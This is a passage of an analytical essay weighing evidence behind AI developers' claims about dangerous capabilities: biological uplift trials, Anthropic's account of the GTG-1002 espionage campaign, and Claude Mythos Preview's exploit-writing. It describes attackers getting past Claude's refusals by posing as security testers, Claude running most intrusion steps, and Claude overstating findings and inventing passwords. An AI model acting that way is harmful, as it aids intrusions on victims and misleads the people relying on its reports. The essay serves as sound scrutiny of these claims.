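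The laboratory trial may understate the danger from a determined attacker, who could spend months learning to use the models or wait for someone to build better tools on them. It may also overstate the danger, because the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and never had to acquire the materials. Newer models that make fewer mistakes would remove one of the barriers the trial found, but nobody can tell from the 2025 data how much difference that would make.

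### Whether the test reports support their conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2025 that developers' evaluation reports mostly do not support the conclusions the developers draw from them. He complained that companies publish scores, often strong ones, and declare the model safe enough without explaining why or saying which scores would have changed their minds. OpenAI's o3 had matched or beaten experts on three of its four biology tests, but OpenAI placed it just below the High threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in biology, but it gave scores only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human results for comparison. Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 4 for the lower standard of protection, and Stein-Perlman called two of Anthropic's thresholds absurd, including the one in the uplift trial.

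The case of Sonnet 4 partly supports his view. It scored 55% and 63.5% on the two long virology tasks, and Anthropic's rule called for further evaluation of scores between 50% and 80%. Anthropic pointed out that the model was below 80%, but a score has to be below 50% to rule the ability out. Its uplift of 1.70 was better evidence, although the participants had used an earlier and probably less capable version.

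Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation makes models look less able than they are. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had got 0.51 from the previous model. On some of Meta's hacking tests, other researchers raised a model's score from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind recalculated one of its own results to allow several attempts, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. He described these examples as cherry-picked, and none is from biology, so they do not show how much developers understate biological abilities. But underestimating models' abilities weakens claims that they are safe and supports caution like Anthropic's with Opus 4.

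The companies answer some of this in their documents. Anthropic keeps certain thresholds and results secret because they are sensitive, but shares them with its outside testers. OpenAI acknowledges that its scores are lower bounds. The METR post offers the practical defence that rigorous trials take many weeks, while companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A commenter who replied to Stein-Perlman expected companies to publish only what suits them, but thought that outsiders' ability to test released models limited how much companies could hide.

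These replies explain missing trials and missing details better than missing reasoning. Secrecy can't account for a threshold that no score could reach, and a company can write down in advance which result would change its decision without delaying a release. (STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests, is an attempt to close gaps of this kind.)

### What the reports of 2026 added

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) went further than a system card by assessing all of the company's models together with their safeguards. It rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk for new kinds of weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic wrote that it was still significantly uncertain about the risk from Opus 4 and later models because it did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed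 about how much hands-on know-how matters, and its tests used harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

For Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, Anthropic reused the Opus 4 uplift trial from nine months earlier, although the best score on the second long virology task had since risen from 72% to 91%. Anthropic reserves new uplift trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter safeguards. This makes sense for the company because Opus 4.6 would get the strict safeguards whatever a trial found, but it leaves the public without an estimate of how much more the newer model helps. METR, which had access to unpublished material, reviewed a different part of the same report, on AI that automates research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion there.

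By August, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold for known weapons, according to an account carried by Webull. It now rated the risk from both known and new weapons as low. If that wording is exact, the rating for known weapons had risen by one level.

Anthropic also disclosed a failure of the safeguards these ratings depend on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the biological filters had been off for contractors' traffic for eleven months. Anthropic fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, on the assumption that it had not left out the worst.

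The precautionary ratings of 2025 have become routine. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, and did the same for new versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Blocking so much also shuts out legitimate scientists, which is a serious drawback when nobody has measured the danger well.

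Safeguards of this kind work only while the developer controls the model. RAND tested several models that anyone can download and found them comparable to the leading ones, with protections that were cheap and easy to remove. The availability of such models affects the choice of baseline. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, which shows how much AI has added altogether. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial that instead compared novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, a rival model. This comparison shows how much one more release adds, so on its own it can hide how much the total has grown, as with GPT-2's last step. Reflection's participants, like Anthropic's, only wrote plans, but the company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

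## The November 2025 report of an AI-run espionage campaign

The biological weapons warnings concerned attacks that nobody had seen, but on 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported an attack that had already happened. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a tool with which Claude writes and runs programs, against about 30 organizations, and AI did 80 to 90% of the work. An observed attack can be very strong evidence of danger, but Anthropic published little that outsiders could check.

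According to Anthropic, the group, which it labelled GTG-1002, built a program that split each break-in into small tasks and passed them to Claude. Claude is trained to refuse such work, but the hackers got around this by posing as employees of a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude then looked for weak points in the targets' systems, broke in where it could, and collected and sorted data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and contacted the authorities.

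### Whether it happened, who did it and how often it worked

The report makes several claims that need separate evidence. To support the claim that the campaign took place, it describes the campaign stage by stage and gives two worked examples, but it includes no logs, prompts or names of victims. The claim is still fairly easy to believe, because Anthropic was admitting that hackers had fooled its product, and one of its managers, Logan Graham, later repeated the account to Congress under oath. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, found the basic story unsurprising because many steps of a break-in resemble ordinary programming.

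The report names China without giving any evidence. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, later gave some in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state operations. The targets also suited China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more that he could not disclose. The working hours are weak evidence, since several countries share China's time zone and a careful group could fake the schedule. The overlap in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but only people who have seen the data can judge it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American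 model whose owner was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen.

Anthropic wrote that it had validated "a handful of successful intrusions", but it did not say how many there were or how it had checked them. The method matters because, as Anthropic acknowledged, Claude frequently overstated its findings to the hackers and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that didn't work. A transcript in which Claude announces a successful break-in is therefore poor evidence of one. Anthropic also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its investigation. The victims could have confirmed the break-ins once Anthropic had notified them, but Anthropic did not say in the report whether any did.

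The claim grew as others repeated it. CyberScoop's article opened by saying the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations, although that was the number targeted. At the congressional hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner called it the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country that we know of". Anthropic's report mentions targets in multiple countries without naming any, and Graham's written statement describes the targets as foreign governments and global companies.

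### The missing indicators of compromise

Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces that other organizations can look for on their own systems. Examples are the network addresses and domain names the attackers used, and file fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from files' contents to identify them. A security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by The Stack, also expects a threat report to name the attackers' tools, classify their methods and recommend defences.

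Anthropic's report contains no indicators of compromise. Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. A chemical manufacturer could read that the hackers had targeted its industry, but it had nothing to search its records for. Notifying the known victims only partly solved this, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no actionable intelligence, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable.

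Other companies had published more. The Stack cites an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity, which included indicators. Volexity inferred from several clues that another group, also believed to have links to China, was using language models. OpenAI's threat report from the same month classified attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements, but had not wanted to give them to the general public. He did not say why. Security is a plausible reason, since hackers can learn from published addresses which of their machines investigators have found, and imitators can use details of a successful method. Another possible reason is legal, though Anthropic did not cite it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act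 of 2015 gives American companies privacy and liability protections when they share threat data, which may make established channels more attractive than open publication.

Beaumont's two complaints also conflict a little. If the hackers used common tools that security teams already detect, fingerprints of those tools would have added little and would have matched many legitimate security tests. Network addresses would have been more useful, at least until the hackers changed them.

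Indicators could have helped outsiders confirm that the campaign took place, but only records of the hackers' sessions could have shown how much of it Claude ran. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but asked to see prompts, code samples and failures, and to know how often people had to step in. Anthropic could have let an independent evaluator inspect such records in confidence. It could also have published the number of successful intrusions and how it calculated the 80 to 90% figure, neither of which would have helped hackers.

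### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Anthropic describes the figure in several ways. In the report, it is a share of "tactical operations" or "tactical work", while people supplied 10 to 20% of "total effort". Anthropic's shorter summary, published under the same title, applies it to the whole campaign. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) records two more versions from Graham. He called it a share of the work that had previously required humans when speaking, and a share of the campaign's tasks in writing. None of these documents defines a unit of work.

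The answer depends on the unit. The report's two examples, a break-in and the copying of a database, list what Claude and the human operator each did and for how long. They allow a rough calculation:

| What is counted | Claude's share in the break-in | Claude's share in the database theft |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 86 to 99% | 86 to 99% |
| Steps listed | 14 of 16 (88%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Final approvals | None | None |

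The step counts happen to fall within Anthropic's range, but they would change if someone listed "scans" and "maps" as one step. Time is no better a unit, because an hour of a program running isn't comparable to an hour of an expert's attention. The human times also look short. The operator in the break-in example spends 2 to 10 minutes reviewing Claude's findings and approving the attack, although the report states that Claude's errors made it necessary to validate all its results carefully.

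Both examples also leave out the framework. Klein told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people spent 1,000 hours building it, and that for each of 30 targets Claude then ran for 10 hours and people worked for half an hour. Claude's share of the hours is 95% if the building time is excluded and 23% if it is included. If the group used the same framework on 300 targets instead of 30, the second figure would rise to 72%. The high figure could therefore fairly describe running the campaign but still be very misleading about the work needed to start one.

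Anthropic inferred its figure from the speed of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity. At its peak, the campaign sent Claude several requests per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands per second" in its summary, then corrected it the next day. No person could have approved each request at that speed, so much of the work must have run automatically. But we can't tell from the speed whether Claude or the framework's own code decided what to do next, or how many of the requests achieved anything. The activity also mostly kept to office hours, which is a little surprising if Claude needed so little supervision.

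Even a well-defined percentage would not measure uplift. An ordinary network scanner does nearly all the work of scanning a network, and hackers have had scanners for decades. Easterly made this point when she wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools. Anthropic's preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of a team of ten is more useful, because it compares the campaign with one that had no AI. Anthropic did not publish the basis for that estimate either.

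Tentler also challenged the figure, asking in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. But Anthropic had claimed that Claude did most of the work, not that the work usually succeeded, and its report describes plenty of nonsense. Legitimate testers were also getting good results by then. Another witness at the hearing, the security investor Michael Coates, cited new Stanford research in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network.

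Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly took positions in between. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen saw a hybrid operation under human direction and thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, called the attacks trivial but found it alarming that the AI had largely coordinated them. The article concludes that exactly how much the AI did hardly matters, since even partial automation makes espionage easier. It does matter for judging who can run such a campaign, because a group that cannot build the framework gets none of the benefit.

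### Whether it marked a fundamental change

Anthropic wrote in its summary that "a fundamental change has occurred in cybersecurity" and that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out such large attacks. But the report's evidence came from one campaign by a group that Anthropic itself called well-resourced and professionally coordinated, so it shows what skilled people can do with Claude and little about what beginners can do. Graham was more careful before Congress. He called the campaign "one data point on a trendline" and acknowledged that it had produced no fundamentally new techniques.

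Ars Technica asked how useful the automation was when so few break-ins succeeded, and whether people using older methods would have done better. Nobody can answer that without comparing the campaign to similar ones run with those methods. A low success rate may not matter to a spy agency, though. If one operator can attack 30 organizations in the time it used to take to attack three, four successes out of 30 are better than one out of three.

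Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta published open models, so LeCun had an interest too, and a motive to exaggerate does not show that a particular claim is false. The Stack recalled a more relevant precedent from 2024, when Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, claimed that an earlier Claude model could identify complex vulnerabilities. An outside researcher then pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the fix in the published example.

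Anthropic released more evidence in June 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year for malicious hacking. Only 54 of them (6.5%) had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 did. GTG-1002 also received the highest possible score on Anthropic's risk scale. These findings support the claim that the campaign was unusual for its time, and suggest that most hackers were still using Claude for simpler things. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise, according to the paper. The paper also revealed that a person had directed the final download of stolen data in the GTG-1002 campaign.

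### Later accounts and the September 2026 misuse report

Official bodies took up the case quickly but mostly repeated Anthropic's account. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) sent a letter asking the company to testify, and the letter's description of the campaign came from Anthropic's report. The entry in MITRE ATT&CK attributes the campaign to a group with a "likely China nexus", but its details follow Anthropic's account too closely to count as independent confirmation. Better confirmation could come from victims or from the organizations that received the indicators, which Graham testified included other leading AI labs.

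Anthropic later published a much longer report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which The Next Web dates to 10 September 2026. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it gave outsiders considerably more to check. Several of the hacking cases have sections for indicators of compromise. The report also names malicious programs, hackers' aliases and a website that one criminal ran. In the most elaborate case, a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence spied on Ukrainian and other European targets, partly through hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft had described the same hotel method in July, so readers could compare the two companies' findings.

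Some of the old problems remain. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in one data theft, again without defining the work. But it added that the thieves had taken login tokens for more than 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours, which the victims could check against their own records. Anthropic also stated that it had picked the most notable cases, so they do not show how common such attacks are. A news report again inflated the numbers. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described the Russian campaign as having hit more than 20 organizations, but Anthropic's count included every organization targeted, even those that appeared only in the group's plans.

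The new cases support the 2025 forecast better than GTG-1002 did. In one, a lone political hacker broke into at least four websites. In another, a group in China that included two undergraduates ran an automated search for software flaws. If Anthropic's descriptions are accurate, people without a state agency's resources were by then running the kind of campaign it had warned about. The September report mentions the 2025 campaign but adds no evidence about it, and calls the group "suspected" state-sponsored, though Anthropic had originally expressed high confidence.

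## Claude Mythos Preview: testing the claim of a leap in hacking ability

Some outsiders could test the model behind Anthropic's next major warning, though they could not inspect the hackers' sessions in the espionage case. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would give only to selected organizations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement, said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at this work, and that Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of severe flaws, with at least some in each of the major operating systems and browsers. Eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations would use the model to secure their software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

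### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Anthropic claimed a leap in two skills, finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review of the debate by someone with a background in penetration testing (attacking systems with their owners' permission), compares a vulnerability to a design weakness in a padlock and an exploit to a pick that takes advantage of it. An attacker needs both skills. A defender can often do without the exploit, but has to tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms.

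A model may be good at one of these skills and poor at the other. A month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. But being able to exploit flaws also helps a model find them, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

### What Anthropic published at launch

The technical evidence came from Anthropic's own security researchers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they put a program and its source code on an isolated system and told the model, in effect, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file. Another copy of the model then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

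They described a few of the results in detail:

- In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely.
- In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, it found a 16-year-old flaw that would be hard to exploit.
- In FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an attack that takes full control of a server, with no human help after the first instruction.
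- In Linux, it combined up to four flaws to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine.

They also reported that after several thousand scans of Linux, the model had found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but it could not exploit any of them remotely.

These were selected examples, and Anthropic had good reason to withhold most of the others. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so details would have helped attackers. For some of the withheld findings, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which work like file fingerprints. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check that it matches the hash from April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the file behind a hash could be empty. Other companies could publish hashes in the same way with little effort.

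The claim of thousands of severe flaws rested mainly on the model's own ratings. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining findings were equally good, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands relied on just 198 manual reviews.

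The way the reports were chosen is a bigger weakness than their number. A random sample of 198 reports would give a 95% range of roughly 85 to 93% around the 89% figure, which is precise enough. But Anthropic sent its contractors the reports with the highest severity, after the model had discarded those it rated false or trivial, so the results may not hold for the rest. The 89% figure also measures agreement about severity, not the true-positive rate, which is the share of reviewed reports that prove to be real flaws. A contractor who agrees with a rating presumably accepts the flaw as real, but Anthropic did not publish how many reports the contractors or the model had rejected.

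### The Firefox test

The most striking result at launch was that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for the web browser Firefox, while Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Mythos Preview was given 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox 147. It had to turn a crash into an attack that read a secret and copied it to another folder. It had five attempts per group, or 250 in all, and succeeded in 72% of them. It gained partial control in another 29.

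Because the model started from known crashes, the test measured its ability to exploit bugs, not to find them. The test also ran only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox and other protections the real browser has. The sandbox keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so a hacker attacking someone using Firefox would also need a way out of it.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, but nearly all of those successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic repeated the test without those two, Mythos Preview still did much better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. This comparison is less striking than the 181 successes, but it reflects the range of the model's skill rather than its reliability.

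None of these conditions explains the gap between the models, since Opus 4.6 was also tested without a sandbox. But they do limit what the result shows about the danger to Firefox users. Anthropic wrote in the main text of its earlier post on Opus 4.6 that Firefox's other defences would have stopped the exploits, but it put the same caveat in a footnote in the Mythos post. Further down in the Mythos post, Carlini and colleagues wrote that all the exploits they discussed ran with every defence enabled, which contradicts the footnote.

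Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had been used to attack complete browsers. In one case, according to Carlini and colleagues, the model and its testers built a web page that could give an attacker control of a visitor's operating system. But the browser makers had not fixed the flaws, so Anthropic gave outsiders only a cryptographic hash.

When Anthropic earlier tested Mythos Preview on older Linux flaws, the model had sometimes recalled published instructions. In June Anthropic released a test on flaws that software makers had disclosed after the model's training data ended, so it could not have read about them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model turned such flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits in hours instead of weeks.

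### Objections from Khlaaf, Marcus, Schneier and Lie

In an interview quoted in AI Now Institute's *‘Safety first’ puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, complained that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She added that keeping the model private, even from independent evaluators, made it harder for experts to check the claims while helping the company look responsible.

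In their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie also asked how often the model had wrongly flagged sound code. They called the published examples a "highlight reel". If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them, so the unpublished false-alarm rate affects how much work the model can replace. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but they wanted independent audits, overall performance figures and funded access for researchers. They also misdescribed the Firefox test, writing that Mythos had found the flaws itself and turned them into 181 usable attacks.

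Anthropic had partly answered the question about false alarms. Many of the flaws were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, and an ordinary testing tool can confirm these automatically. Carlini and colleagues had seen no false positives in FFmpeg. The tool confirms that an error exists, but not that an attacker can use it. It also doesn't work for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets people in without a password. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check these nearly as well, so a false-alarm rate would have been most useful for logic flaws.

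The lack of a comparison with other tools is harder to excuse. Anthropic pointed out that automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw. That is impressive, but an example chosen because other tools missed it cannot show which method finds more flaws, since it leaves out those the other tools would catch and the model would miss. Anthropic could have run the model and the other tools on the same programs, with the same budget, and counted the real flaws each one found.

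The day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus raised three objections in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*: testers had turned sandboxing off, freely downloadable models could do a fair amount of the same work, and Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models. He was right about the sandbox in the Firefox test, but the FreeBSD attack did not depend on that test. Checking his other two objections required measurements that hardly anyone outside Anthropic could make in April.

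### AISLE's test with small models

The security company AISLE supplied the evidence for the claim about downloadable models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving small, cheap models the code that contained two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw is much subtler, and only one of the eight explained it fully.

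The models had a far easier task than Mythos Preview, because Fort gave them the faulty function, while Mythos Preview had searched an entire operating system. For the OpenBSD flaw, he also told them in the prompt which kind of number error to consider. He did not ask them to build working exploits, and he stated all these limits himself. He also had no access to Mythos Preview, so he could not test it in the same way.

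Fort's post included one check for false alarms, in which he gave more than 25 models a short, harmless program that looks open to attack. Many wrongly called it vulnerable, including some large and expensive models, while a few small ones got it right. But he had not checked whether the models could recognise that the showcased flaws had been fixed in repaired code. After publication, a reader gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code. Only one was right every time, and three were wrong every time. Flagging both the broken and the repaired code does not show that a model can tell them apart, so the eight correct answers were weaker evidence than they had seemed.

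In *System Over Model*, Fort answered some of the criticism with a second experiment. AISLE built a simple scanner that passes every file to a cheap model, checks the answers with more calls to a cheap model, and needs no hints about where to look. Most of the models tested found the FreeBSD flaw in at least two of three runs on the file containing it, and did not report it once it had been repaired. AISLE then scanned the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic checks, and staff examined the best 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. They found several new bugs, some of which FreeBSD's developers confirmed. All the experiments together cost less than $100 in model use, not counting the time people spent on review.

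Others had less success with cheap or public models. clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 files with two downloadable models. One found the FreeBSD flaw but reported it among many false positives. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes an experiment in which Semgrep, which sells code scanners, gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the right files and a general instruction like Anthropic's. None found either flaw. These results fit Fort's main argument that the software around a model matters as much as the model. But if cheap models need an expert's scanner and prompts to find what Mythos Preview finds after a one-paragraph request, Mythos Preview is still more useful to someone without that expertise.

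AISLE also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells a system for finding software flaws, which Fort later promoted in a post titled *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. Schneier apparently advises AISLE, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, which cites LinkedIn. In their essay, Schneier and Lie cite AISLE's test as evidence that cheaper models could replicate many of Anthropic's examples, a stronger claim than Fort made about his results.

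### Two versions with one name

The best early evidence from outside Anthropic came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

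The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but that nobody could yet tell whether it could break into well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved attacking industrial control equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment.

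Then OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No catastrophe followed the release, and some sceptics concluded that Mythos Preview had never been special. But much of the early testing had used a version of Mythos Preview from before the April launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that this version was close to GPT-5.5. Project Glasswing's members received a much stronger one. The newer version did better on both simulations when AISI tested it in May.

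| Test | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, April version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-step network attack | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ExploitBench: flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | No result | 16 to 18 | 1 to 2 |

Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If both versions were equally good at the 32-step attack, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The ExploitBench results are more convincing. That test gives a model known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the standard protections switched on, and scores how far the model gets towards running its own code there.

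The difference between models was also harder to see on tests where scores were near the maximum. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, treated Mythos Preview's 83.1% on the benchmark CyberGym, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, as a sign of ordinary progress. But some of CyberGym's tasks are described so vaguely that Epoch AI puts the highest achievable score at 95% or lower. If the ceiling is 95%, Opus 4.6 fell about 28 points short of it and Mythos Preview about 12. (Anthropic later raised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, which would reduce its shortfall to 21 points.) On Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved every task Anthropic gave it, so a stronger model could only tie with it.

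### A clear advance in exploitation, a less clear one in discovery

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about exploitation, into a single scale and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. A seven-month lead contradicts Marcus's description of the model as only incrementally better, although the low end of the interval would be a fairly modest jump. The scale also includes results that developers reported about their own models, such as Anthropic's on a test it designed.

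The model's ability to find flaws is harder to judge. The best models were already close to the maximum score on every test of this ability that Epoch AI found. Software makers disclosed a far larger number of severe flaws after the launch, but Anthropic's credits had also greatly increased spending on the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Newport points out that Anthropic had already said Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws. Epoch AI also cites the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which had already been checked with other AI tools.

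Some evidence points the other way. XBOW, a security company that Anthropic gave access to the model, called it a major advance and found it substantially better than earlier models at spotting possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code. XBOW also said that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run and probably the better choice for most purposes. XBOW's test covered websites, and Epoch AI could not confirm further details of the test.

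A comparison at a fixed budget has to include the time people spend checking false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong model finds one serious flaw in 1,000 runs at $20 each, and a weak model finds one in 20,000 runs at 20 cents each. The runs cost $20,000 for the strong model and $4,000 for the weak one. Suppose also that each false alarm takes $100 of an expert's time, and that the strong model raises 5 and the weak model 400. The totals become $20,500 and $44,000. If an automatic filter removed enough of the false alarms, the weak model would be cheaper again. So whether Mythos Preview was a leap for defenders depends in large part on the false-alarm rate that Khlaaf, Schneier and Lie asked for.

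Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. It concluded that the model was clearly a large improvement in exploit development, but that its improvement in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. Anthropic's launch claim covered both skills, but by June the public evidence supported it well only for exploit development.

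### Who has had access since

Anthropic monitored how its first partners used Mythos Preview but did not block their requests, because it had vetted them and they needed the model's full abilities. On 2 June, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would add about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so. A week later it released a successor as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it describes as two configurations of the same model, with Fable 5 for general use. The public could use a model of this class about two months after the first announcement, though with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests.

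In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw a familiar routine of "scare, hype, release", which he traced back to GPT-2. But Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had better safeguards. Releasing one in June was consistent with that plan, provided the safeguards worked.

Security professionals can apply for versions with fewer restrictions. In October Anthropic opened three levels of access to those who qualify, covering models that include Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 in Anthropic's own hacking tests. Models that anyone can download can also provide these abilities. AISI found that their lag behind the best models in hacking was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, but cautioned that this did not show whether they would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

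## After the Mythos warning: flaws found, fixes made and attacks seen

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe software flaws. The evidence for this claim was 198 reviewed reports. Anthropic also warned that, without safeguards, such abilities could make cyberattacks of all kinds "much more frequent and destructive". By early December, seven months of figures on the flaws were available, and officials in several countries had begun to report more attacks.

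### Counting the serious flaws

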